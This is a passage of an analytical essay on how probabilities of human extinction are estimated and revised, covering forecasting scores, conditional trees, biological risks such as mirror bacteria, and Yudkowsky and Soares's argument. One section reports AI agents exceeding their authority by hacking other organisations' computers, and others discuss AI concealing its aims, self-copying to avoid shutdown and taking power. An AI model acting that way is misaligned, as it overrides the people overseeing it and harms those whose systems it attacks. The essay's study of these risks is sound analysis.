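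The essay recommends that researchers propose claims that can fail, such as that a particular training method will produce deceptive behaviour, and then try to refute them. It adds that no model connects such findings to a probability of extinction. That is true when the probability is given without an explanation. If the estimate instead rests on a pathway with separate steps, a finding about deception obviously bears on one of them, even if the later steps remain guesses.

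### How long a track record has to be

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that checking a forecaster's overall record, rather than a single forecast, doesn't work for rare events. In their thought experiment, forecaster F always gives an event its true probability. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, so G overestimates a one-in-a-million chance by a factor of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts each would have to make before F had a 95 per cent chance of getting the better score.

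The number of forecasts needed depends on which of two common scoring rules is used. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is based on the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score would need an estimated hundred million or so forecasts, and the Brier score about a trillion.

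These numbers are so large mainly because F and G are forecasting different events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only about one question in a hundred is rare enough for G to answer it wrongly, and luck on all the others swamps the difference. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, because two people who both say 60 per cent get the same score whatever happens. The number of questions needed is roughly

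N ≈ (1.645 × *s* / *d*)²

where *d* is F's average advantage per question, *s* is the standard deviation of the gap between their scores on one question, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to a 95 per cent chance. For the logarithmic score:

| Questions that F and G answer | *d* | *s* | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different ones, of every probability | 0.000025 | 0.7 | about 2 billion |
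| The same ones, of every probability | 0.000025 | 0.005 | about 110,000 |
| The same ones, all with a true probability below 1% | 0.0025 | 0.05 | about 1,100 |

The 2 billion in the top row is higher than Narayanan and Kapoor's hundred million because they gave only an order of magnitude and left out the constant factors. But choosing the questions sensibly makes the task about two million times smaller, which is small enough for a forecasting tournament to attempt.

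A simpler test doesn't require a perfect forecaster for comparison. Suppose someone gives each of 300 independent events a 1 per cent chance. About three should happen. If none does, that is evidence that the estimates were too high, because the chance of seeing none if they were right is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. In general, evidence this strong against a forecaster who gives a probability of *p* too readily takes about 3/*p* events. That is 90 events for a forecaster who often says 1 in 30, and 3,000 for one who often says 1 in 1,000. Narayanan and Kapoor call systematic overestimation of rare events "empirically undetectable", which seems too strong for 1 per cent and about right for one in a million.

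It is still hard to find questions that are enough like extinction. Three hundred questions about whether a given government will fall next month would show whether a forecaster uses "1 per cent" carelessly about governments. But a forecaster who is careful there, with a long history of coups to look at, might still be careless about a danger with no history. The events also have to be independent, because a single ceasefire could make three hundred questions about one war all turn out the same way.

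Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty and can never recover, whereas overestimating a rare event adds very little to her penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that a forecaster who is unsure should report the higher end of her range, and they count this among the reasons why estimates of extinction may be too high. Suppose she thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent. The average, about 0.5 per cent, is fifty times the lower figure. It is both her best report under the rule and the right credence for someone in her position, as in Bates's simulation of AI risk. This remains true even though her answer will probably look too high once the facts are in.

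Their doubt about the tournament's scoring rule is more convincing. Forecasters earned bonuses for predicting one another's forecasts, on the theory that the truth is the best guess at what other diligent people will say. Now that the medians are public, the best guess in a repeat of the tournament may be the old median, so estimates could converge even if nobody had learned anything.

### What moves a number

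Suppose a woman's 1 per cent is the product of three steps, each conditional on the ones before it:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01

Researchers then find that the second step is ten times less likely than she had thought. She replaces 0.2 with 0.02, and her overall estimate drops to 0.1 per cent. Anyone who accepts the finding and her estimates for the other two steps has to accept the new figure.

Someone who gives a 1 per cent probability without an explanation has to apply Bayes' rule to the whole claim at once. Their odds are 1 to 99, and they need a likelihood ratio for the finding. With a ratio of 1/10, they too would end at about 0.1 per cent. But to justify 1/10 rather than 1/2, they have to think about how extinction would come about and how much of the risk depends on that step, which is the explanation they left out. Until they supply it, they can only keep their number or adjust it by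 intuition.

People who give the same number may also have to revise it differently. Suppose a third person reached 1 per cent through steps of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.0123. If the first step turns out to be certain, the woman's estimate doubles to 2 per cent, while the third person's rises only to 1.1 per cent. Someone who saw only "1 per cent" from each would not expect this difference. People have tried to compare the models behind such numbers by asking many questions of the form "How likely is this outcome if that event happens?" and seeing which events matter most to whom. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* gives the eight-week study on AI as an example. It also suggests borrowing another person's steps and filling in one's own probabilities, since correcting a flawed model is much easier than building one.

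### Weight and resilience

The economist John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), distinguished the probability of a claim from the *weight* of the evidence behind it, which is roughly how much relevant evidence there is. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight. Two engineers might both say a type of bolt has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, one after testing 10,000 bolts and seeing 100 fail, the other after testing 100 and seeing one fail. The first engineer's evidence has far more weight.

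The difference appears when the engineers test another bolt. If it fails, the first engineer's rate rises from 1 to 1.01 per cent, and the second's rises from 1 to nearly 2 per cent. If the next hundred bolts all hold instead, the first rate falls to 0.99 per cent and the second to 0.5 per cent. Philosophers call a credence *resilient* if plausible new evidence would move it little. Credences with great weight are usually resilient, but you can't tell a credence's weight or resilience from the probability alone.

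In the same year as Keynes's book, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where they understand the situation too poorly to do so. Cosmos Institute complains that a probability of doom makes uncertainty look like risk. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint, citing research that lists three dimensions of confidence in a forecast. They think forecasts of extinction from AI do badly on two of them, a sound basis in evidence and a narrow range of reasonable opinion.

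A man who has no idea what would count as evidence for or against extinction will also keep his number through any amount of news, for a reason that has nothing to do with weight. His estimate can look as steady as the first engineer's, which barely moves because one bolt is a small part of what she knows. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to ask what would change each person's mind. The engineer can answer at once (a few hundred failures in the next thousand bolts, for example), but the man can't.

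In the eight-week study, the median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues found that many participants did not attribute even those changes to the arguments they had heard. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said that policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. Other people can at least examine that reason, because it concerns how well society will respond.

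### Evidence that fits both sides

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, gives a more technical reason why some estimates of extinction risk may never converge. It calls a probability *canonical* if it stays about the same across all reasonable scientific frameworks, given the evidence. The chance of a large asteroid impact is canonical because astronomers who start with different views will move towards the same figure as they track more orbits, even if no such impact happens first.

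The essay argues that people who expect doom from AI and people who expect safety can both explain everything that has happened so far. Another year without a catastrophe fits both views about equally well, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and under Bayes' rule it should barely change anyone's probability. Better reasoning would not help, because the argument applies even to an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power.

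Some evidence may even push people's estimates further apart. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* gives a hypothetical case in which a company's new AI model finds a large number of unknown security flaws in software. Someone who fears that AI will escape control sees abilities outrunning safeguards and raises her estimate. Someone who thinks of AI as a risky operation on a dying patient expects the scare to prompt regulators to act and lowers his. If she starts at 10 per cent and doubles her odds, she ends at about 18 per cent, and if he starts at 1 per cent and halves his, he ends at about 0.5 per cent. Both have followed Bayes' rule, but her estimate has gone from ten times his to about 36 times his.

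A commenter objected that aliens whose planet had never been struck could still calculate what an approaching meteor the size of the Moon would do to it. The essay replies that the aliens know the mechanism, whereas people dispute the mechanism in the case of AI. The commenter also thought ordinary knowledge of algorithms, economics and politics contains plenty of evidence, because people on both sides constantly argue from it. This seems partly right. The mathematics shows what follows if two views predict the same evidence equally well, but it can't show that any two actual views do.

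The essay also claims that a thousand years of safe AI would not change the disagreement, but this is true only if the people who predict a catastrophe give no indication of when to expect it. Someone who expects a 10 per cent risk in each century gives a thousand safe years a 35 per cent chance. Those years would be about three times as likely if there were no risk, so they would be evidence against that person's estimate.

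The essay's second argument is that no finite period of observation could confirm an event defined as a "permanent loss of humanity's potential", because humanity might still recover afterwards. One outcome that Rosenberg and colleagues counted as an existential catastrophe was a world economy that stays below a trillion dollars a year for at least a million years. This problem applies to existential catastrophe in Ord's wide sense but much less to extinction, because it would be fairly clear when extinction had occurred.

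To get past the deadlock, the essay proposes that rival camps agree in advance on an event that must come before the catastrophe, and on which way it should shift their views. Its example is an AI system that acquires $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own. If one camp thinks this is likely in the next ten years and the other thinks it is very unlikely, what happens in that time will favour one of them.

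### Conditional trees

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) had already begun to look for such events in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, asking each for a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and then for earlier events that would shift that probability substantially. A *conditional tree* is a diagram of these events, with a different probability of extinction at the end of each branch. The interviews produced 75 questions about such events, each with a definite answer. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their own probability of extinction.

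Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of how one branch works. A concerned participant puts the risk at 25 per cent and names an indicator that has a 20 per cent chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate falls to 6.2 per cent, and if it doesn't, her estimate rises to 29.7. These numbers have to balance:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

If they don't, her forecasts are inconsistent, and anyone can point that out today. But the forecasts can all be wrong even if they are consistent.

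McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by *value of information*, which measures how far a forecaster expects the answer to move her estimate. A question about a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen therefore has a low value. The table gives the average value as a percentage of the maximum, which is the value of learning for certain whether AI will cause extinction.

| Question | Share of the maximum |
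|---|---|
| Does AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response? | 6.34% |
| Do AI systems deprive many people of assets, votes, movement or other rights? | 3.55% |
| How much revenue does deep learning bring in? | 1.68% |
| Do developers have to disable or destroy an AI that is seeking power? | 1.59% |
| Do extinction-level pathogens become feasible? | 1.37% |
| Best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites | 0.28% |

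Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, though the exact ratio doesn't mean much with only eight forecasters. The low values are more striking. Even the most informative question, which concerns a disaster that has already killed many people, was worth only about a sixteenth of an oracle's answer. These values also depend on forecasters' predictions of how much they would change their minds, which McCaslin and colleagues propose to check as the questions resolve in 2030.

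Several of the questions are now open to the public. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on a forecasting website, defines the final outcome as AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. For each of four earlier indicators, visitors give one probability of extinction if it occurs and another if it doesn't. The difference between the two shows how much a visitor's estimate depends on that indicator, even if the visitor never explains it.

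In the eight-week study, one of the best early indicators was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer should reduce the typical gap between a concerned participant and a sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5 per cent. Most of the disagreement did not depend on anything the participants expected to see by 2030. Another informative indicator for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, perhaps because participants would take such a change as a sign of evidence they had missed.

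### AI agents that exceed their authority

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that little evidence can change anyone's beliefs about extinction from AI "one way or another". In 2026, AI developers reported that some of their agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had acted outside their authorisation, sometimes by breaking into other organisations' computers. These reports are a good test of the claim because sceptics had described this kind of evidence in advance. Rosenberg and colleagues found that sceptics would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities, though theoretical arguments usually left them unmoved.

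The reports are most relevant to the third of Carlsmith's premises, that systems which would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems which would but are still attractive to use. They are also somewhat relevant to the fourth, that systems in use will seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage, although breaking into a computer is far less serious. The strength of the evidence depends on how often agents would overstep their limits if the danger were small. If developers set an agent to practise hacking and don't make clear which computers it may attack, it may attack the wrong one without any tendency to seek power. Such cases would then be common even in a fairly safe world.

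Suppose, generously, that the reports and everything else learned since had made Carlsmith's first three premises certain. His 2021 figures for the last three multiply to about 25 per cent, so his estimate would rise from 5 per cent to 25 per cent. The superforecasters' figures for the same three multiply to about 0.5 per cent, so their estimate would rise from 0.2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Both estimates would have more than doubled, but the gap between them would have grown from about 5 percentage points to about 24.

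That happens because the reports barely cover the later steps. They don't show whether a system could keep power once governments and companies tried to shut it down, or how it would kill people who live far from any computer. Developers noticed these incidents, which is mildly reassuring, but an agent that nobody noticed would not appear in any report. Someone who expects warnings to bring stricter controls can also take the incidents as good news, much as in the security flaws example.

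They don't clearly settle the questions from the conditional trees either. The question about a power-seeking AI lists hacking among the relevant behaviours, but also requires that developers try to disable or destroy the system at a cost of more than $5 million.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 claim was too broad. Evidence can change a reasonable person's estimate if the estimate is broken into steps that the evidence bears on. Their claim was closer to the truth about the last steps, which account for most of the disagreement between Carlsmith and the superforecasters. Someone who gave 3 per cent without explanation before the reports cannot show whether it is still the right answer after them.

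### Regression to the inscrutable

The dangers that are hardest to study also receive the highest estimates, as Ord's table shows. In *#18 David Thorstad*, on their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert asked Thorstad about this pattern, which he calls "regression to the inscrutable". He defines it as the tendency of effective altruists to "place increasing confidence in the least evidentially and scientifically tractable risks". He said that asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war all turn out on examination to be unlikely to cause human extinction, and that concern then moves to future AI or biotechnology, about which there is much less evidence.

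Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that this inference is good if someone already knows that existential risk is high this century, because ruling out the dangers that people can study then shows that the risk must come from the others. Without that knowledge, he thinks, ruling out the first group is evidence that the total risk is low, and the estimates for the remaining dangers should probably fall too. Gibert compared this to a book whose author admits in the preface that it must contain a mistake somewhere. If one of its fifty sentences is certainly false and the first forty-nine are true, the fiftieth must be false. But if nobody knows that there is a mistake, finding that forty-nine sentences are true gives no reason to suspect the last.

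*We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* defends at least part of the pattern. Suppose a person first hears of several possible dangers and gives each a 10 per cent chance of being a major threat. She should expect closer study to make her less worried nine times out of ten. She can study climate change closely, so her estimate for it will probably fall, but she can't yet do the same for AI, so that estimate stays at 10 per cent. She therefore ends up most worried about the danger she understands least, without having made a mistake.

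The essay compares this to two slot machines, each with a 10 per cent chance of always paying. The first has a model number, so a player can ring the manufacturer and will most likely learn that it never pays. If so, the second machine, which has no markings, is the better bet because its chance is still 10 per cent. A commenter objected that 10 per cent is far too high for an idea that merely sounds alarming, and suggested an upper limit of about 2 per cent. The essay's writer replied that he meant only the few most plausible dangers, and that it is reasonable to start below 1 per cent for most alarming ideas. When nobody can study a danger, the starting figure largely determines the final one.

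The slot machine example explains why a worry might stay the same, whereas Thorstad alleges that it grows. How the worry should change depends on how the dangers are connected. For example, we might study ten alarms and dismiss nine of them.

- If exactly one of the ten must be real and each is equally likely, the chance that it is the tenth rises from 10 per cent to 100.

- If the ten are independent, the tenth stays at 10 per cent, as with the slot machines.

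- If nobody is sure how reliable such alarms are, the tenth falls. Suppose it is equally likely that 20 per cent of them are real or that only 1 per cent are. Each alarm then starts at 10.5 per cent, and after nine dismissals the tenth is down to about 3.4.

Most people who estimate existential risk are probably closest to the third case, because the same community has raised many of the alarms using similar kinds of argument. This partly supports Thorstad. He mentions the fear of self-replicating nanotechnology, and the essay on speculative risks mentions the fear of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s. If those fears proved wrong because their mechanisms didn't work, that is a reason to lower an estimate for AI based on similar reasoning, but a much weaker reason to lower one based on how AI systems have behaved.

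## Dangers whose pathway is secret or unknown

Someone who gives a high probability of extinction without describing a pathway may have a good excuse. The pathway may be too dangerous to publish, nobody may have thought of the danger yet, or the danger may come from an opponent clever enough to win in a way that people can't foresee. These excuses could apply, in that order, to Ord's entries for engineered pandemics, unforeseen dangers and AI, which together make up about 88 per cent of the sum of his table. But someone with no reasons for their estimate could offer the same excuses, so outsiders need a way to tell the difference.

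### Engineered pandemics

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues why he puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and from natural ones at only 1 in 10,000. Natural diseases evolve to spread, and killing people is at most a way of spreading, whereas a person may design a disease to kill. He doubts that much of the risk comes from research accidents, because the diseases that researchers modify are not thousands of times worse than the wild ones. Governments have far more resources than anyone else, but would presumably try hard not to infect their own people. He guesses that most of the risk this century comes from individuals or small groups who want to kill everyone. They have little capability at present, but a technique that once required a leading scientist can become usable by a student within a few years. As more people become able to use such techniques, it becomes more likely that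 one of them has this very rare motive.

Good evidence supports the early steps. The Soviet Union continued its biological weapons programme for years after signing the treaty that bans such weapons, and cults have tried to kill large numbers of people. The later steps are much harder to support. A group would have to make a disease that worked as intended, the disease would have to reach nearly everyone despite efforts to stop it, and any survivors would have to be unable to recover.

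Thorstad's 2023 essay on Ord's chapter focuses on that gap. He accepts that laboratories have had accidents and that states have built biological weapons, but he finds hardly any argument from these facts to a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe. One reader replied that evidence from 2023 can't show what amateurs will be able to do in 2085. Other defenders of high estimates add that the lack of small engineered pandemics so far means little, because few people can make one yet. These replies are reasons to avoid a very low number, but they don't supply the missing steps in the argument.

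Secrecy can excuse only part of a missing explanation. Publishing an estimate of how often groups will try to kill everyone, or of how well survivors could rebuild, is much less dangerous than publishing a recipe for a weapon. Suppose all the risk came from one pathway with four steps: a group tries, it makes the disease it wants, the disease kills nearly everyone, and the survivors never recover. If the other three steps each had a 1 in 2 chance, making the disease would need a chance of about 27 per cent for the total to reach 1 in 30. If they each had a 1 in 5 chance, the total could not exceed 1 in 125, even if a secret method made producing the disease certain. A defender might answer that the death toll depends on the disease and is therefore secret too, but she could still argue in public for her estimates of the first and last steps.

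The results of the 2022 forecasting tournament suggest that this gap leaves room for wide disagreement. Experts gave a median of 1 per cent for human extinction caused by an engineered pathogen by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.01 per cent. These estimates differ a hundredfold, compared with eightfold for AI. The experts may have known things they couldn't write in a discussion thread, or they may have shared a mistaken assumption that nobody else was in a position to challenge.

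### What a refusal to explain is worth

An *information hazard* is a harm that could come from publishing true information. Even a vague warning can create one. Wiblin and colleagues report that a treaty against biological weapons directly inspired Japan's programme in the Second World War, because its founders reasoned that weapons the Western powers wanted to outlaw must be worth having. Ordinary debate can be hazardous too. Ord hopes that nobody answers the sceptics who say a disease couldn't kill everyone, list the obstacles, and ask how anyone would get around them.

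Thorstad ran into this problem when he began writing about biological risk. He asked prominent effective altruists, some of whom worked on biosecurity, what the danger was supposed to be. They told him the details were too hazardous to share. He suggested that they ask an outside body, such as a government health agency or the CIA, to assess the danger, and they declined. One of them said he could understand why Thorstad didn't believe them, and that they could accept that.

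A listener can estimate how much such a refusal should change their mind. Suppose specialists who had found a real pathway to extinction would refuse to describe it 95 per cent of the time. Specialists who were mistaken about their pathway would also think it dangerous, so perhaps they would refuse 80 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, which raises a credence of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 840. The specialists' belief in the danger is separate evidence, and may deserve more weight. They have information that outsiders lack, but people who can discuss a subject only with a few trusted colleagues are unlikely to form independent opinions about it. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that people shouldn't simply trust those who say they have heard scary things, though readers need some of that trust to accept his own estimate of 1 in 30. He admitted that he had held back "quite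 a lot" on the subject.

Critics shouldn't infer much from the weakness of the published pathways. If specialists keep the most convincing ones secret, the published ones will look weak whether or not a strong one exists. But secrecy also keeps mistakes from being corrected, because a biologist who could see at once why a feared disease wouldn't work never gets the chance to say so.

### Checking a secret argument

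Other people can check an argument that hasn't been published. The physicists who rejected Teller's fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere worked in secret. They could still find out whether he was right, because several of them had the necessary knowledge and were free to attack his reasoning.

Biology also has a precedent. In late 2011 an American advisory board read two unpublished papers on a bird flu virus and recommended that the journals leave out important details. The following March, after seeing revised versions and hearing more evidence, the board voted unanimously for publishing one and 12 to 6 for publishing the other. The votes let outsiders see that well-informed people disagreed, and roughly how much, without revealing any methods. But the board was voting on publication and did not estimate the chance of extinction.

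A similar panel could review a secret pathway to extinction. To be convincing, it would need members who could find mistakes and had no stake in the answer, and some of them would have to try to refute the argument. It could then publish its members' names, the number who dissented, and a probability for each step. If such a panel endorsed 90 per cent of real pathways and 10 per cent of mistaken ones, its endorsement would have a likelihood ratio of 9. That would raise a credence of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 110, far more than a refusal to explain could. A specialist can reasonably decline to publish, but one who also refuses any confidential review by qualified outsiders is asking for much more trust.

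Researchers can also narrow down some of the risk without naming a threat. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, a post from the biosecurity team at the funder Coefficient Giving, mentions examples that its writer won't describe in public. It divides all biological threats by what they attack: human bodies, agriculture, or the Earth's ability to support people. Physical limits make some of these threats much less worrying. For example, if all photosynthesis stopped tomorrow, there would be enough oxygen for more than 1,000 years. The post puts over 95 per cent of the risk on threats to human bodies, less than 5 per cent on agriculture and less than 1 per cent on the environment.

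These shares are judgements, and a reader can't work out the size of the total from them. The post is still informative because its writer knows at least some of the secrets. Over the years he has become more doubtful that a biological threat could cause human extinction directly, even in exotic cases. He attributes most of the existential risk to indirect routes, such as a collapse from which people can't rebuild or an AI system that uses biological weapons to take power. In a table like Ord's, the AI cases belong under either pandemics or AI, but not both.

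### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024 a group of scientists chose to publish a detailed warning about mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, but life on Earth mostly uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist of the opposite forms. None exists, and The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that the scientists thought the ability to make one was at least a decade away. They warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that it might thrive if it escaped or someone released it. A 299-page technical report set out the evidence.

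Several members of the group had regarded creating mirror organisms as a long-term scientific goal, and changed their minds because of their own analysis. Their warning is more credible because they had something to lose by it. Publishing was also safer than for most biological threats, because nobody could act on the information soon and the people who most needed to hear it were scientists who might otherwise have started the work.

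Outsiders can therefore say which steps they doubt. *Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology* points out that the report covers only bacteria that feed on nutrients from their surroundings, not mirror viruses, which could not use the cells of ordinary hosts. Mirror bacteria would start at a disadvantage because they could use fewer of the nutrients around them. According to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a 2026 Russian-language news report from kz24.news, British scientific advisers noted that a mirror structure might help a bacterium escape the immune system but might also make it worse at infecting cells.

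Another step is whether people could protect themselves. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I* says its writer once assumed that survival might require something like spacesuits and airlocks. After more calculation, he thinks existing respirators and good air filters could protect a household even from mirror bacteria, though it's still uncertain whether enough people could have them. Anyone who had given a probability for this pathway would know to revise the part about protection.

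The warning has been well received. *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, in CNRS Le journal, from the French national research organisation, reports that 38 scientists are behind it and that researchers around the world have taken up the subject. *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" nobody should create mirror life. According to *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026), some of the scientists who think mirror organisms will become possible are pushing to ban the research or restrict it heavily. According to kz24.news, a scientific advisory board to the UN Secretary-General warned in 2026 that the consequences could be catastrophic, and researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, in July proposed a strategy to prevent anyone from creating mirror life.

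People can share this agreement about what not to build while holding very different probabilities. Researchers lose little by giving up mirror organisms, because they can still make useful mirror molecules for medicine. A biologist who gave a released mirror bacterium a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a global catastrophe could oppose creating one as firmly as a colleague who gave it 1 in 2. They can use the published report to find out why their estimates differ, but Ord's readers can't do the same for the part of his 1 in 30 that rests on what he held back.

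### Dangers that nobody has named

Ord also gives a probability of 1 in 30 to unforeseen human-made dangers. This estimate can't come with a description of the pathway, because a danger whose pathway had been described would no longer be unforeseen.

A person who reasons by Bayes' rule divides their credence among hypotheses. If they give all of it to an incomplete list, every other hypothesis gets zero, which no evidence can raise. The usual remedy is to add a *catch-all hypothesis*, "none of the above". *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* (MichaelDickens, 2020) discusses what this means for existential risk. A comment under the essay quotes Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 that it would be foolish to be confident that we have already imagined all the significant risks. It also quotes John Leslie, who feared a nasty surprise like the hole in the ozone layer, which people caused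 with a technology they had thought harmless.

A catch-all hypothesis is hard to update. Suppose a doctor considers three diseases and "something else", and then finds a rash. She knows how often each of the three diseases causes a rash, but nobody knows how often an unknown disease would. If the rash fits all three badly, she can raise her credence in "something else", but she can't calculate precisely how much. Someone with a catch-all for human extinction has even less evidence to use, because another uneventful year fits nearly every hypothesis.

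The best argument for a substantial figure is that people have often discovered new dangers. Ord imagines asking the scientists of 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years. They would have left out engineered pandemics and AI, and also nuclear weapons, since nobody discovered fission until 1938. They would probably have left out climate change too, because few scientists took it seriously before the 1960s. On Ord's figures, those four dangers make up about 71 per cent of the risk over the century from 2020. Unforeseen dangers make up only about 18 per cent, so he is assuming that people today can foresee dangers much better than the scientists of 1930 could.

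As a rough calculation, suppose people discover four more such dangers in the next hundred years, and each has on average fifty years in which to cause a catastrophe. The level of risk the argument can support then depends on how dangerous a typical new discovery is.

| If each new danger is as bad, on average, as | Chance per century from each | Total from four, over half a century each |
|---|---|---|
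| Nuclear war, climate change, engineered pandemics and AI | 3.4% | about 1 in 15 |
| The same without AI | 1.2% | about 1 in 42 |
| Nuclear war and climate change only | 0.1% | 1 in 500 |

Ord's 1 in 30 lies between the top two rows. But those rows rely on his estimates for AI and engineered pandemics, which also lack a fully supported pathway. Someone who doubts those estimates should also lower his estimate for unforeseen dangers. In 2015, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave "unknown consequences" 0.1 per cent, about one thirty-third of Ord's figure.

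The history of nuclear weapons supports Ord less clearly than it first appears to. MichaelDickens distinguishes dangers that are already possible but unnoticed from those that depend on future technology, and gives nuclear winter as an example of the first kind. People had nuclear weapons for nearly forty years before anyone proposed that smoke from burning cities could darken the sky and ruin harvests. Ord thinks it was reasonable then to fear that nuclear war might end humanity, even though nobody had found the right mechanism. But he later concluded that there was no known pathway from nuclear winter to extinction either. So people who suspected they had missed a danger were right, but it may not have been an extinction risk.

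MichaelDickens is no more than 50 per cent confident in the argument from discovery and considers several objections to it. One is that newly discovered dangers may look worse than old ones only because nobody has studied them closely yet. Another is that people may become better at preventing catastrophes before the new technologies arrive. Ord gave this second reason for not putting his estimate above 1 in 30, though he told Wiblin and colleagues that he was less able to defend the figure against a higher one.

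Perhaps few new kinds of danger remain. Wiblin suggested that AI covers the dangers from computers, pandemics those from the life sciences and nuclear weapons those from physics, and asked what was left. Stefan Schubert made a similar point in a comment on the essay, but added that people may have overlooked specific dangers within these broad categories. Someone making a list in 2020 might have counted mirror bacteria under either engineered pandemics or unforeseen dangers. If they counted them as unforeseen and now list them separately at 1 in 1,000, their figure for unforeseen dangers should fall from 1 in 30 to about 1 in 31, leaving the total unchanged. But finding a new danger suggests that there are others, which could raise the figure again.

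People can still test an estimate of the risk from unforeseen dangers by comparing old lists of dangers with later ones. If lists from 1980 and 2000 missed little that now seems serious, the estimate should be small. The comparison would measure how well people predict their later worries, some of which may be mistaken. It can't show how likely any of the dangers is to end humanity.

### Losing to a better player

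Eliezer Yudkowsky has a different reason for not describing a pathway. In essays from 2008, he considered a game of chess against Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. Yudkowsky couldn't predict Kasparov's moves without being about as good at chess, but he could predict that Kasparov would win. An opponent who moved at random would be just as hard to predict but very easy to beat, so the forecast depends on knowing what Kasparov is trying to do and how good he is at it.

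Chess players can put numbers on such forecasts. In the Elo system, a player's rating goes up and down with their results. If a player's rating is *D* points below their opponent's, their expected score (counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half) is

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

A club player rated 1,600 has an expected score of about 1 in 1,000 against a champion rated 2,800. Someone can be nearly certain before the game that the champion will win, without describing any of the moves.

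Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply this reasoning to AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies train AI systems without understanding how the systems work, so a system can end up with aims that nobody intended. In their view, a system much more capable than humanity would pursue those aims, and people would die because they were in the way or because the system had other uses for the resources that keep them alive. The book includes a story in which an AI called Sable ends humanity, but they present it only as an illustration. They think the ending is much easier to predict than the events that lead to it.

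The comparison with chess supports one step of this argument, that a far superior opponent would probably win. The argument also needs support for the claims that someone will build such an opponent, that its aims will conflict with people's survival, and that the contest is one it can win. Even if a superior opponent were certain to win such a contest, the probability of defeat would be 1 in 8 if each of these three claims had a 1 in 2 chance of being true, given the ones before. The book's title is conditional on somebody building the system, so a reader who accepts everything in the book still needs to estimate how likely that is before giving an overall probability.

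Greater intelligence isn't enough to win every contest. Anyone who plays noughts and crosses carefully can draw against a perfect opponent, and a chess champion left with only a king can't checkmate a beginner. An AI system might start with few resources of its own and depend on people for electricity and repairs. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a clever system could conceal its aims until it no longer needed people. This is reasonable, but it describes part of a pathway, so others can ask for evidence of it.

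Losing a contest also doesn't have to lead to extinction. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that humans control their future in a way that blackbirds and orangutans don't. Orangutans have lost control of their future to a more intelligent species, which has destroyed much of their forest, but they still exist. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that defeat would lead to extinction therefore depends on their claim about what the winner would want, which the chess example can't support.

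The most important difference is that thousands of past chess games have shown how ratings predict results, so the club player can expect to lose, but there is no record of contests between humanity and a more capable opponent. The 2026 cases in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers begin a record of much smaller contests, and more such results would strengthen the comparison. Without them, a forecast that AI would certainly win depends on a theory of what intelligence can achieve.

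Some of the book's main critics question whether such an AI would appear without warning. The philosopher William MacAskill objected that a system can have somewhat wrong aims without being catastrophic, and that developers can learn from weaker systems before they build stronger ones. In the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier wrote that the argument seems to depend on a sudden leap in ability, which the book does little to defend. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that lessons from weak systems may fail the first time a system is strong enough to defeat people, who wouldn't get a second attempt.

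### RAND's search for a pathway

In 2025 researchers at RAND tried to find out how an AI system could cause human extinction through nuclear war, a pandemic or climate change. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* why this would be harder than many people assume. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports the researchers' conclusion that extinction caused by AI is possible but extremely difficult, and that a pandemic is a more serious threat than the other two routes. Much of the difficulty comes from the size of the human population. A disease that killed 9,999 of every 10,000 people would still leave about 800,000 alive, many of them in places that are hard to reach.

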